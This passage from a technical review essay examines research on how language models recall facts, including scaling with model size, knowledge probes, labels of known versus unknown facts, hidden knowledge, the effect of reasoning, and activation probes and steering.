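Model size has a smaller effect on a more direct measure of how obscure a fact a model can recall. Smith and colleagues looked up how often other works had cited each paper that a model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the 405-billion version. Across ten models, the median fell by a little more than half with each tenfold increase in size. Larger models recall less-cited papers, but most of the papers they recall are still well cited.

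### Signal, noise and the S-shape

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with a simple picture of memory. A model represents each concept as a direction in an N-dimensional space. It learns far more than N concepts, so the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Retrieving one concept therefore produces its signal plus some interference from the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, and Smith and colleagues use this as the noise level.

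The next assumption is that a concept's signal grows as a power of its frequency f in the training text. The model recalls the concept when

f^b > 1/√N.

If N in turn grows as a power of the parameter count, P^g, taking logarithms gives

b log f + (g/2) log P > a constant.

More exposure strengthens the signal and more parameters reduce the noise, and these effects add on a logarithmic scale. If b and g both equal 1, a model with 100 times the parameters would need a tenth of the exposure to reach the same accuracy.

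Under this condition, each concept is either above the noise or below it. The curve for a whole topic is gradual because frequencies vary within the topic. A few of its papers are very well known and most are obscure, so as a model grows, it recalls progressively more obscure ones. Smith and colleagues assume that frequency falls as a power of rank, which makes the share recalled a power of P times a power of S. They then use a logistic function to turn the logarithm of that share into a quality score, because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1. The S-shape therefore doesn't follow from the theory, and the data support it only modestly, since the logistic curve explains 60% of the variation in quality and a straight line explains 57%.

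The theory does suggest that the curve is so shallow in S because extra papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. If b and g are both 1, the fitted constants imply that ten times as many papers raises a typical fact's exposure by only about 40%. The range of 9.6 orders of magnitude in papers would then correspond to about 1.5 orders of magnitude in mentions. That is hard to reconcile with the BLOOM curve, which is ten orders of magnitude wide and used a count much closer to mentions, so b and g probably aren't both 1 in general.

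The kind of answer the models gave changed along the curve. At the bottom, which the paper calls the floor, they filled in a template. Only 22 of the 215 references from the one-billion-parameter Llama were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

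On the steep part of the curve, models often found a real paper but got some of its details wrong. The share of fully verified references rose from 30% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion, while the share the program couldn't verify fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Further gains should shrink as accuracy approaches its maximum. The best model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 85%, but scored 90% on climate change and 43% on rural dropout prevention.

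### How far to trust the formula

Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency adds another 18 points. Much of the rest comes from differences between developers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 32%, while the Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 5%. A gap that large corresponds to a roughly 25-fold difference in size under the formula.

The fit uses 384 model-topic pairs, but they come from only 16 models and 24 topics and aren't independent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the true uncertainty is therefore larger than the published error bars. Long extrapolations are especially risky. The paper estimates that 90% quality on the rarest topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, but its printed constants give about 33 trillion.

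The largest models also fit the topic trend less well. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rank correlation between topic frequency and quality was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to scores being compressed near the ceiling, but compression alone doesn't change the order of the topics. The formula still predicts a rise from 56% on the rarest topic to 94% on the most common. With only ten references per topic, noise could hide some of that trend. Topic size may also affect such a model less.

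The prompt left little room to abstain, since it required ten references and told the model to provide "only" the list, with no commentary. The models produced 98% of the references requested, and the team recorded one outright refusal to cover a topic. Because the models abstained so rarely, the results are close to a true accuracy curve, although each model chose which papers to cite. A model can fill a list on energy with ten famous works, so part of the topic effect may reflect how many famous works a topic has.

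The study is observational. Larger models often also have better training data, and nobody varied the two separately. Smith and colleagues say that showing that frequency plays a causal role would require controlled training.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers many more models and tests recall of specific facts with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Examples include the capital of Norway (tier 1), the year a small town in Maine was founded (tier 5), and the body of water that an obscure river in northern Russia flows into (tier 7). The revised version removes 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and scores each of 201 models by its average accuracy over the seven tiers.

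Li counts refusals as failures, so the clearest curves come from models that rarely refuse. Google's four Gemma 3 models in the table below gave a right or wrong answer to at least 94% of questions in every tier. GLM-4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model from another developer, run here in its reasoning mode, answered almost as often. These models' scores are therefore close to the accuracy they would have if forced to answer.

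| Tier | Gemma 3, 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion | GLM-4.6, 357 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 79% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% | 48% | 64% | 96% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 24% | 36% | 93% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 7% | 15% | 71% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 6% | 33% |
| 7 | 1% | 13% | 6% | 8% | 15% |

The smallest model is right about half the time on tier 2, the 12-billion-parameter model on tier 3, and GLM-4.6 between tiers 5 and 6. GLM-4.6 does unusually well for its size, with a score typical of a model with about a trillion parameters. The scores in the bottom row are mostly luck, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma beats the 27-billion-parameter one there.

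The tiers aren't evenly spaced on any scale of exposure, so the width of the transition can be measured only along the rows, in terms of model size. On tier 3, the accuracy of the four Gemma models follows a logistic curve with a slope of about 2 per tenfold increase in parameters, not far from the 1.48 that Smith and colleagues found for references. At those slopes, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% on a fixed set of questions takes a model 100 to 1,000 times larger.

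### Why the total looks like a straight line

For 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li finds that average accuracy rises by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. A straight line explains 91% of the variation. But each tier on its own is supposed to follow an S-shaped curve,

accuracy in tier i = Lᵢ/(1 + e^(−kᵢ(log N − mᵢ))),

where N is the parameter count, mᵢ is the tier's midpoint, kᵢ sets its steepness and Lᵢ is the highest accuracy it can reach.

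The sum of several S-curves can be nearly straight if their midpoints are evenly spaced, because one tier's curve begins to climb as the previous one levels off. In the fitted data, a tenfold increase in model size adds 7 points on tier 1 (which nearly every model has mastered), 30 on tier 4 and 2 on tier 7.

The even spacing comes from Li's design, though. Because Li sorted the questions by which of six landmark models could answer them and dropped those that broke the order, the first landmark should know one tier out of seven, the second should know two, and so on. The scores Li reports are very close to that:

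| Landmark | Parameters | Implied by the design | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 86% | 86% |

A straight line fitted to the values the design assigns to the five landmarks of known size rises by 17 points for each tenfold increase in size and explains 99% of the variation. The design therefore largely determines both the slope and the straightness of the line. With different landmarks or unequal tiers, the line would probably have curved.

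Dropping the disorderly questions, about 15% of the candidates, affects the slope less. If accuracy on them were unrelated to model size, putting them back would reduce the slope from 15.9 points to about 13.5 and probably add scatter.

The design doesn't force the other 88 models to fall near the line. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Models from different developers evidently learn facts in a broadly similar order. The logarithm of model size also explains 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, which was built without Li's landmarks, although this result covers only ten models.

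### Which parameters hold the facts

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks and uses only some of the blocks for each token, so its total size can be many times its active size. If facts are spread across all the blocks, total size should predict knowledge better than active size. In Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation among 41 such models, while active parameters explain 41%. Smith and colleagues also found that these models fit the general trend when plotted by total size.

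The gap may be smaller than those percentages suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* that most of the models in Li's first version had between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow makes any correlation look weak. Using active instead of total parameters increased the typical error in estimated size by only about 13%. Total size still looks like a slightly better guide.

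Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Li counts refusals as failures, so more frequent refusals could be hiding an improvement in knowledge. But the first version of the study, which also penalized wrong answers, found no trend either, and that result held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

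### How refusals and guesses distort size estimates

Li mainly wanted to use a model's score to estimate its size when the developer keeps that secret. Small errors in the score lead to large errors in the estimate. The score rises 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, so a model that loses ten points by declining questions it could have answered would be estimated at less than a quarter of its actual size.

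Penalizing wrong answers helps models that refuse and hurts those that guess. On tier 6, GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 52% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 to 10%. With no penalty, Li estimates 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. A penalty of 2 points per wrong answer changes the estimates to 1.3 trillion and 1.5 trillion. The line fits the open models about equally well under both scoring rules, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either.

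An undisclosed scoring rule mattered even more. In the first version, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot on hard questions. Their higher scores made the line flatter, so it reached a frontier model's score at a larger size. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. They don't trust the lower estimate either, and its 90% interval runs from about 0.3 trillion to 8.3 trillion.

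Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty and reports wide ranges, and its estimate for GPT-5.5 now runs from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters. The finding that larger models know more rare facts doesn't depend on these choices.

### Room for facts

Li argues that what a model knows reveals its size, because a fact that the model can't work out from other facts has to take up space in its parameters. Li cites two measurements of this storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on synthetic facts and found about 2 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues (2025) used another method and found about 3.6.

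At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. Picking out one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so the model would have room for some 15 billion founding years, ignoring the space needed to link each one to its institution. A model of this size that can't give a small museum's founding year therefore has room for that one fact, but the fact has to compete for space with everything else in the training text and may have appeared too rarely to be retained.

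How many facts a model memorizes depends on repetition as well as size. Lu and colleagues (2024), also cited by Li, found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size. They estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the facts. Ordinary training text repeats a rare fact far less often than that.

### Famous subjects, obscure facts

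Accuracy rises with a subject's fame, but more for some facts than for others. Li compared questions that ask for an institution's or place's name with questions that ask when it was founded. For subjects with pages in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. For those with pages in 16 or more, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Most texts about a famous bridge mention its name but not the year it opened.

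Accuracy also depends on the kind of subject. For the founding years of academic journals, models scored about 20 points higher than the number of language editions would predict. For those of towns and other places, they scored 31 points lower. Li suggests that citations keep repeating a journal's details, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its page. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that counts of the subject alone do not predict accuracy on rare facts.

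Averaged over 140 models, recognition of computer scientists rose from 7% for those with fewer than 100 citations to 59% for those with at least 10,000. But with citations held constant, models recognized 23% of researchers with common East Asian names, compared with 45% of those with unusual names. Memories of people with similar names might interfere with one another, as the signal-and-noise account would predict. Ambiguous questions also account for part of the gap. Sturb and LawrenceC found that 86 of the 345 researcher questions used a name shared by at least two established researchers, so a model could know the right person and still describe the wrong one.

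## Sorting single facts into known, weakly known and unknown

A model with 50% accuracy at some level of difficulty may always get half of the facts right and never the other half, or it may get every fact right half the time. The averaged curve looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers ask the model the same question many times and label each fact separately.

### What it takes to know a fact

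A single question is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact, because the model may answer one wording correctly and fail another. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines knowledge of a fact across different wordings of the question. The model passes a wording if it gives the right answer a probability above a threshold, which must be more than 0.5. A fact is "prompt-agnostic" if the model passes every wording, "prompt-sensitive" if it passes only some, and "unanswerable" if it passes none.

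Nobody can try every wording of a question, so Yin and colleagues use a program to search for a good one. It starts from an ordinary question and adjusts the words to make the right answer more probable, while penalizing changes in meaning. On a set of facts called KAssess, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 got 24% right with one plain wording, 50% when a right answer to any of several paraphrases counted, and 70% with the search.

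A search that uses the right answer might lead the model to it even if the model didn't know it. As a check, the team ran the search on false statements. With the search, LLaMA2 produced 3.4% of them, compared with 1.3% when asked a plain question. The search elicited none of a set of fake biological facts. These results are fairly reassuring, but a false statement about a familiar subject may be harder to elicit than a fact the model has never seen, because it has to compete with the true one.

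Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran 104 comparisons between pairs of wordings on 13 models and found no significant differences. But they compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even if the two wordings succeed on different facts.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates an "outward" boundary, which contains the facts a model gets right under every wording tested, from a "parametric" boundary, which contains the facts it would get right under at least one possible wording. One correct answer is enough to place a fact inside the parametric boundary, but failures can't prove that it lies outside, so labeling a fact "unknown" only means that the model failed the tests that were run.

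### Labels from repeated answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2-S ten prompts per fact. Each prompt asked the same question but put a different random set of four worked examples before it. For each prompt, they collected one answer at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 at temperature 0.5, where it picks with some randomness. This gave them 170 answers per fact.

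| Label | Rule | Share of facts | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten temperature-0 answers right | 24% | 98% |
| MaybeKnown | Some temperature-0 answers right | 23% | 68% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random answers ever right | 17% | 14% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 | 36% | 2% |

The last column shows a check on the labels. The team trained the model on other questions of the same kind, then tested it on facts with each label. Accuracy on the Unknown facts stayed near zero, so the model could easily have produced few of them in a different format. Accuracy on these facts was higher when the team used fewer than ten prompts to label them, so fewer prompts put too many facts in the Unknown group.

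Gekhman and colleagues used the labels in an experiment on training. The model learned Unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it started to make mistakes on facts it had known before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same four labels and sets aside some HighlyKnown facts to measure how many of them a model forgets.

### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, applied a simpler version of the method on a far larger scale. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture, and had a language model write one question about each in Arabic and one in English. Five open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters answered every question eight times at temperature 0.7. A fact is known if at least 75% of the answers are right (six or more of the eight),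 weak if at least 25% are (two to five), and unknown otherwise.

This definition of "unknown" is looser than the 2024 one. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a fact right, a test that uses eight answers will label the fact unknown about 99% of the time, whereas 160 random answers would all be wrong only 4% of the time.

For every model, most of the facts were unknown, from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the grading program, which searched each response for the accepted answer, marked some right answers wrong. Other language models rechecked samples from four of the five models and estimated the program's error rate at 5% to 13%, with most of the errors being of this kind.

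A subject's popularity, measured by page views, helped surprisingly little. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the unknown share fell from 91% in the least viewed tenth of subjects to 82% in the most viewed tenth, so the share of facts it got right at least twice in eight answers doubled from 9% to 18%. Even in the most viewed tenth, every model's unknown share was at least 58%. Mozafari and colleagues found that page views barely rank obscure subjects against each other, so a count of mentions might well show a steeper trend.

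The share of known facts rose from 6.5% with Gemma-4-12B to 12.9% with Gemma-4-31B in Arabic, and from 10% to 17% in English. But 83% of facts in Arabic and 80% in English were still unknown to the larger model. Of the facts unknown to the 31B model, 98% were also unknown to the 12B model.

Models from different developers also lacked mostly the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

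The title is a bit misleading, because big sets overlap a lot by chance. If two models each fail a random 90% of the facts, their unknown sets have an overlap of 0.82, while their known sets have an overlap of 0.05. The paper also compares its results with chance. In Arabic, the unknown overlaps were 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level, and the known overlaps were 5 to 12 times. Relative to chance, then, models agree much more on known facts than on unknown ones.

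The high absolute overlap is still useful. When a fact is labelled "unknown" for one model, that label is also right for a model from another family 76% to 99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than labelling every fact unknown.

### Is "weak" a real state?

With only eight answers, luck moves many facts across the cut-offs. If a model's true chance of getting a fact right is p, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution:

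| True success rate | Labelled unknown | Labelled weak | Labelled known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 10% | 81% | 19% | under 1% |
| 25% | 37% | 63% | under 1% |
| 50% | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| 75% | under 1% | 32% | 68% |
| 90% | under 1% | 4% | 96% |

If a model has a 25% chance of answering correctly about a fact, exactly at the cut-off, it gets at least two of eight answers right only about 63% of the time. Even at 50%, well inside the weakly known band, the fact is mislabelled nearly one time in five.

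Aijaz and colleagues measured the noise in these labels by drawing eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts. The new label matched the old one for 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known facts, but only 59.6% of weakly known facts.

The weak band can't be entirely noise. If every fact had a true success rate of either 5% or 95%, some would be labelled weak by chance, but at most 6% of those would get the same label again. A repeat rate of 60% requires a good number of facts that the model really gets right only some of the time.

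A smooth U-shaped distribution of success rates, with most facts near 0%, some near 100% and few in between, can also explain the retest results without a separate state of partial knowledge. A beta distribution with parameters 0.015 and 0.135 has this shape and an average success rate of 10%, close to Gemma-4-12B's. It predicts that 99% of unknown labels, 95% of known labels and 60% of weak labels will repeat, almost exactly what the retest found. The weak category therefore looks like part of a continuum, with arbitrary cutoffs set by the researchers.

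The success rates depend on the temperature. If a question has two possible one-token answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 30%, it would be right 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7 it would be right 23% of the time, just under the weak cut-off, and at temperature 0 it would never be right.

The small share of weakly known facts may help explain why accuracy curves are so gradual. For Gemma-4-31B in Arabic, 83% of facts were unknown, 13% known and only 4% weakly known. If the model's recall of each fact improved slowly as exposure grew by many factors of ten, we would expect many more weakly known facts. It seems more likely that each fact goes from unknown to known fairly quickly, but at very different levels of exposure. However, this is only a snapshot, and the low temperature pushes success rates towards 0% or 100%. The weakly known share was also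 larger, at about 10%, for gpt-oss-120B, which reasons before answering. When the prompts were varied, 40% of PaLM 2-S's facts fell between HighlyKnown and Unknown.

### "I don't know" in Arabic and in English

The prompt in this study asked for a concise answer and didn't mention abstaining. Some models abstained anyway, and how often they did so depended heavily on the language. The table gives the share of unknown facts for which at least one of the eight answers was some form of "I don't know".

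| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

One abstention in eight answers is enough to count, so the share of individual answers that are abstentions is lower. For Llama in Arabic, that share could be from 6% to 51.5%. The grading program recognized only 13 phrases across the two languages, so it may have missed more abstentions in one language than in the other.

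Even so, a tenfold gap is hard to explain by what Llama knows, since all of these facts are unknown to it in the language of the question. The two Gemma models almost never abstain in English, although they lack at least 80% of the facts. Lacking a fact evidently doesn't make a model abstain, and something else, probably post-training, strongly affects whether it does.

### Missing, or only out of reach?

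Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing from the models rather than stored but hard to extract. They point out that the models gave no right answer in eight tries for 91% to 98% of these facts, and that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can pick them out.

Neither point settles whether the model lacks these facts or fails to retrieve them. A model that fails eight times might still produce the fact once in a thousand tries. The probe shows that the model's internal state differs for these questions, but failed retrieval could also cause that difference. The paper partly concedes this, saying that the gap is real for practical purposes whichever explanation is right.

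*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests for hidden knowledge directly. It defines a model's knowledge of a question, under a given scoring method, as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which that method ranks the right answer higher. By its definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on internal activations does better than every score based on the model's output probabilities.

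The team sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. A probe ranked the answers better than the best output-based score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3, so the amount of knowledge that output-based scores miss varies a lot between models.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It gave "Volvo" a probability of about 1% and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 tries. Even so, the probe ranked "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer.

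For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the team added the right answer to the list by hand. The probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model had never got right. Recognizing a right answer is easier than producing it, and a probe might favour a name because it sounds Swedish rather than because the model has stored the fact. The team used questions that are hard to guess, such as who somebody's spouse is, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

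Calderon and colleagues found many more such facts in frontier models. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the article up to the point where the answer appears and tested whether it could supply the answer without reasoning first. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right in more than half of eight tries. To count as known, the fact had to pass the same test on four ordinary questions, two of them reversed (for example, asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played).

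GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but about a quarter to a third of all the facts were not known without reasoning. Direct recall was worst for rare facts. From the most viewed fifth of pages to the least viewed, the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro encoded fell only from 99.5% to 94.5%, while the share of encoded facts that it could recall directly fell from 85% to 63%.

The encoding test may be too generous, because a model that guesses well could use the roughly 100 words of context to guess the answer. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still failed it on 85% of facts and the 27-billion-parameter one on 23%, but larger models may also be better at guessing. The knowledge test is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four only 66% of the time.

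Aijaz and colleagues could still be mostly right about their own facts, since their models are smaller and their facts more obscure. If one in six of the unknown facts were hidden, as in *Inside-Out*, the other five would still be missing. It would be useful to run the encoding test on the Arabic facts, which already come with their source articles.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer. This should help with a maths problem, but it's less obvious why it would help a model recall a birthplace. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance of getting at least one right answer at every number of samples. For Qwen3-32B on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it nearly doubled that chance in some cases.

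Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, still raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so reasoning mode alone doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

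The content of the reasoning also matters. Gemini got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The team extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

The recalled facts can also be wrong. On SimpleQA, 41% of final answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, the gap is smaller, but those with accurate reasoning are still right more often.

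The same fact can be unknown when a model answers directly and known when it reasons first. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning helped models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning may be able to recover more, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that such models don't by default reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that further training improves this reasoning.

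On the Arabic facts the gains were modest. Switching reasoning on raised Gemma-4-12B's known share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Aijaz and colleagues also varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B on about 150,000 of the facts:

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known, Arabic | Known, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
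| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

Using twenty times as much reasoning added less than five points in Arabic and less than two in English. The high-effort figures also overstate performance, because nearly half of those answers hit the length limit before the reasoning finished, and the team had to exclude about 16% of the questions.

Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B wrote about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts as for known ones, so they seem to respond in some way to not having the answer. The paper stresses that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer, but much of that figure follows from how unknown facts are defined. They have at most one right answer in eight, so if all answers took the same amount of reasoning, at least 87.5% of the tokens would come before a wrong answer. And for models that reason by default, any fact they could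 answer correctly because of reasoning would not be labeled unknown. The comparisons between settings are much better evidence that reasoning does little for these facts.

### Finding the boundary with fewer answers

Collecting eight answers to every question takes a lot of computing. The experiments in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* used about 9,950 hours on H100 chips. But one answer is often enough to identify an unknown fact. When that answer was wrong, all eight answers together led to the label "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time. Separating weakly known from known facts takes at least four answers, so Aijaz and colleagues suggest asking every question once and collecting more answers only for the facts the model gets right.

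They also simulate a system that makes one trial attempt and answers only if that attempt was right. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, wrong answers fall from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, and accuracy falls by 1.6 points. However, the simulation checks the trial attempt against the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't have, so the result is best read as a limit on what a very good detector could achieve.

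Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, sort questions without using correct answers. One model writes questions for a smaller one and measures the entropy of each reply, which is higher the more widely the smaller model spreads its probability across words. An agent learns which questions to ask next from a reward for every large change in entropy, up or down. Wang and Lu count questions with an entropy of 40 or less as inside the smaller model's knowledge and those at 170 or more as beyond it. About 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell in between, and Wang and Lu conclude that the transition zone is narrow.

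I don't think the data support that conclusion.

The reward favors jumps between very low and very high entropy, so the agent will collect few questions from the middle regardless of what the model knows. The entropy values also seem to depend on the length of the reply. A single choice among 100,000 words has an entropy of at most 17 bits, so a value of 170 must be a sum over many words, and longer replies will tend to score higher. The paper's examples fit this explanation. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" counts as inside the boundary, while "Are there limits to human creativity?" counts as beyond it, even though the difficulty of that question doesn't come from a missing fact. A model can also be confidently wrong, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer.

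The probe in Aijaz and colleagues' study looks more promising. It reads the model's activations just before the first word of the answer, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown facts was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Popularity alone scored 0.60 at most, so the probe picks up much more than popularity. The task was easy, though, because the team tested the probe on equal numbers of known facts and facts the model never answered correctly in eight tries, and left out everything in between.

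## Signals of familiarity inside the model

Aijaz and colleagues' probe could pick out most unknown facts before the model had written a word of its answer, so some sign of a missing fact must already exist once the model has read the question. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each token's activations can draw on the tokens before it, so those at the last token can reflect the whole question. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through the logistic function:

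score = logistic(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as questions about real and invented people, and then test the probe on new names.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers steer the model. They choose a direction d, often the average activations for familiar names minus the average for unfamiliar ones, and add a multiple of it while the model is running:

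new h = h + αd.

If a positive α makes the model answer more often and a negative α makes it decline more often, the direction can affect whether the model answers. But a large α may push the activations far outside the range that ordinary questions produce, so steering is weaker evidence that the direction normally has this effect.

### How much a model knows about a name

A probe doesn't need a question to estimate what a model knows about a subject. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name. They then used a probe on the activations at the name's last token to predict what share of questions about the subject the model would get right. The data covered 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions for each.

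Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few enormous values dominate the correlation, but the probe also outperformed the logarithm of page views. Even a perfect probe would not reach 1.0, because measured accuracy depends partly on chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question about a subject correctly, its score on five questions will typically be off by about 22 percentage points.

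The probe's score also fell as models hedged on more of the questions about a subject, which we would expect if hedging depends on similar information.

The score seems to measure stored knowledge rather than the ability to state it. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia passages about one subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 16 points and the score by 18. The training also made the model worse on other subjects. The team picked out 85 of these on which accuracy had dropped, from 50% to 24% on average, while the score had barely changed. Copying the activations from a middle layer to a point near the end of the model, which skipped most of the later layers, almost restored the original accuracy. The model still stored the facts, but its later layers were no longer retrieving them.

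The probe gives each subject only one score, which limits its use for deciding when to abstain. Every question about Napoleon gets the same score, even if the model can answer only half of them.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for separate signals of recognition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can use to steer the model. The team counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if Google's Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They excluded everything in between, so the experiment can't show whether recognition comes in degrees.

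They then searched for features that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Steering with the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question in a test set about unknown entities. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and changing the model's weights so that nothing could write to the "unknown" direction reduced them a lot. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, with the added vector about twice as large as the activations.

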